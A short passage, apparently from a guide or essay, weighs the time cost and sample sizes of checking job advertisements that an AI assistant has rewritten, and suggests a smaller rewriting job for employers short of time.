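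The objection is stronger against some steps than others. The procedure takes a full working day longer than publishing the assistant's first attempt unread, and much of that work falls on managers who never asked for the rewrite. A pilot and a random sample make no sense for a batch of 20 advertisements, since someone can read them all. For 400 internal notices that nobody relies on for a job or a contract, the employer could reasonably check 20 and accept a 36% chance of missing a fault that affects one in twenty.

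For job advertisements, employers will be most tempted to shorten the four-hour sample check, but cutting the sample to 20 advertisements would make them far more likely to miss a common error, and would save only two hours and 40 minutes. An employer that can't spare the day would do better to order a smaller job. The assistant could correct only the words that nearly everyone would want changed and leave "competitive", "decisive" and "lead" for later. It would then have much less to ask the employer about, and the employer would have much less to check.
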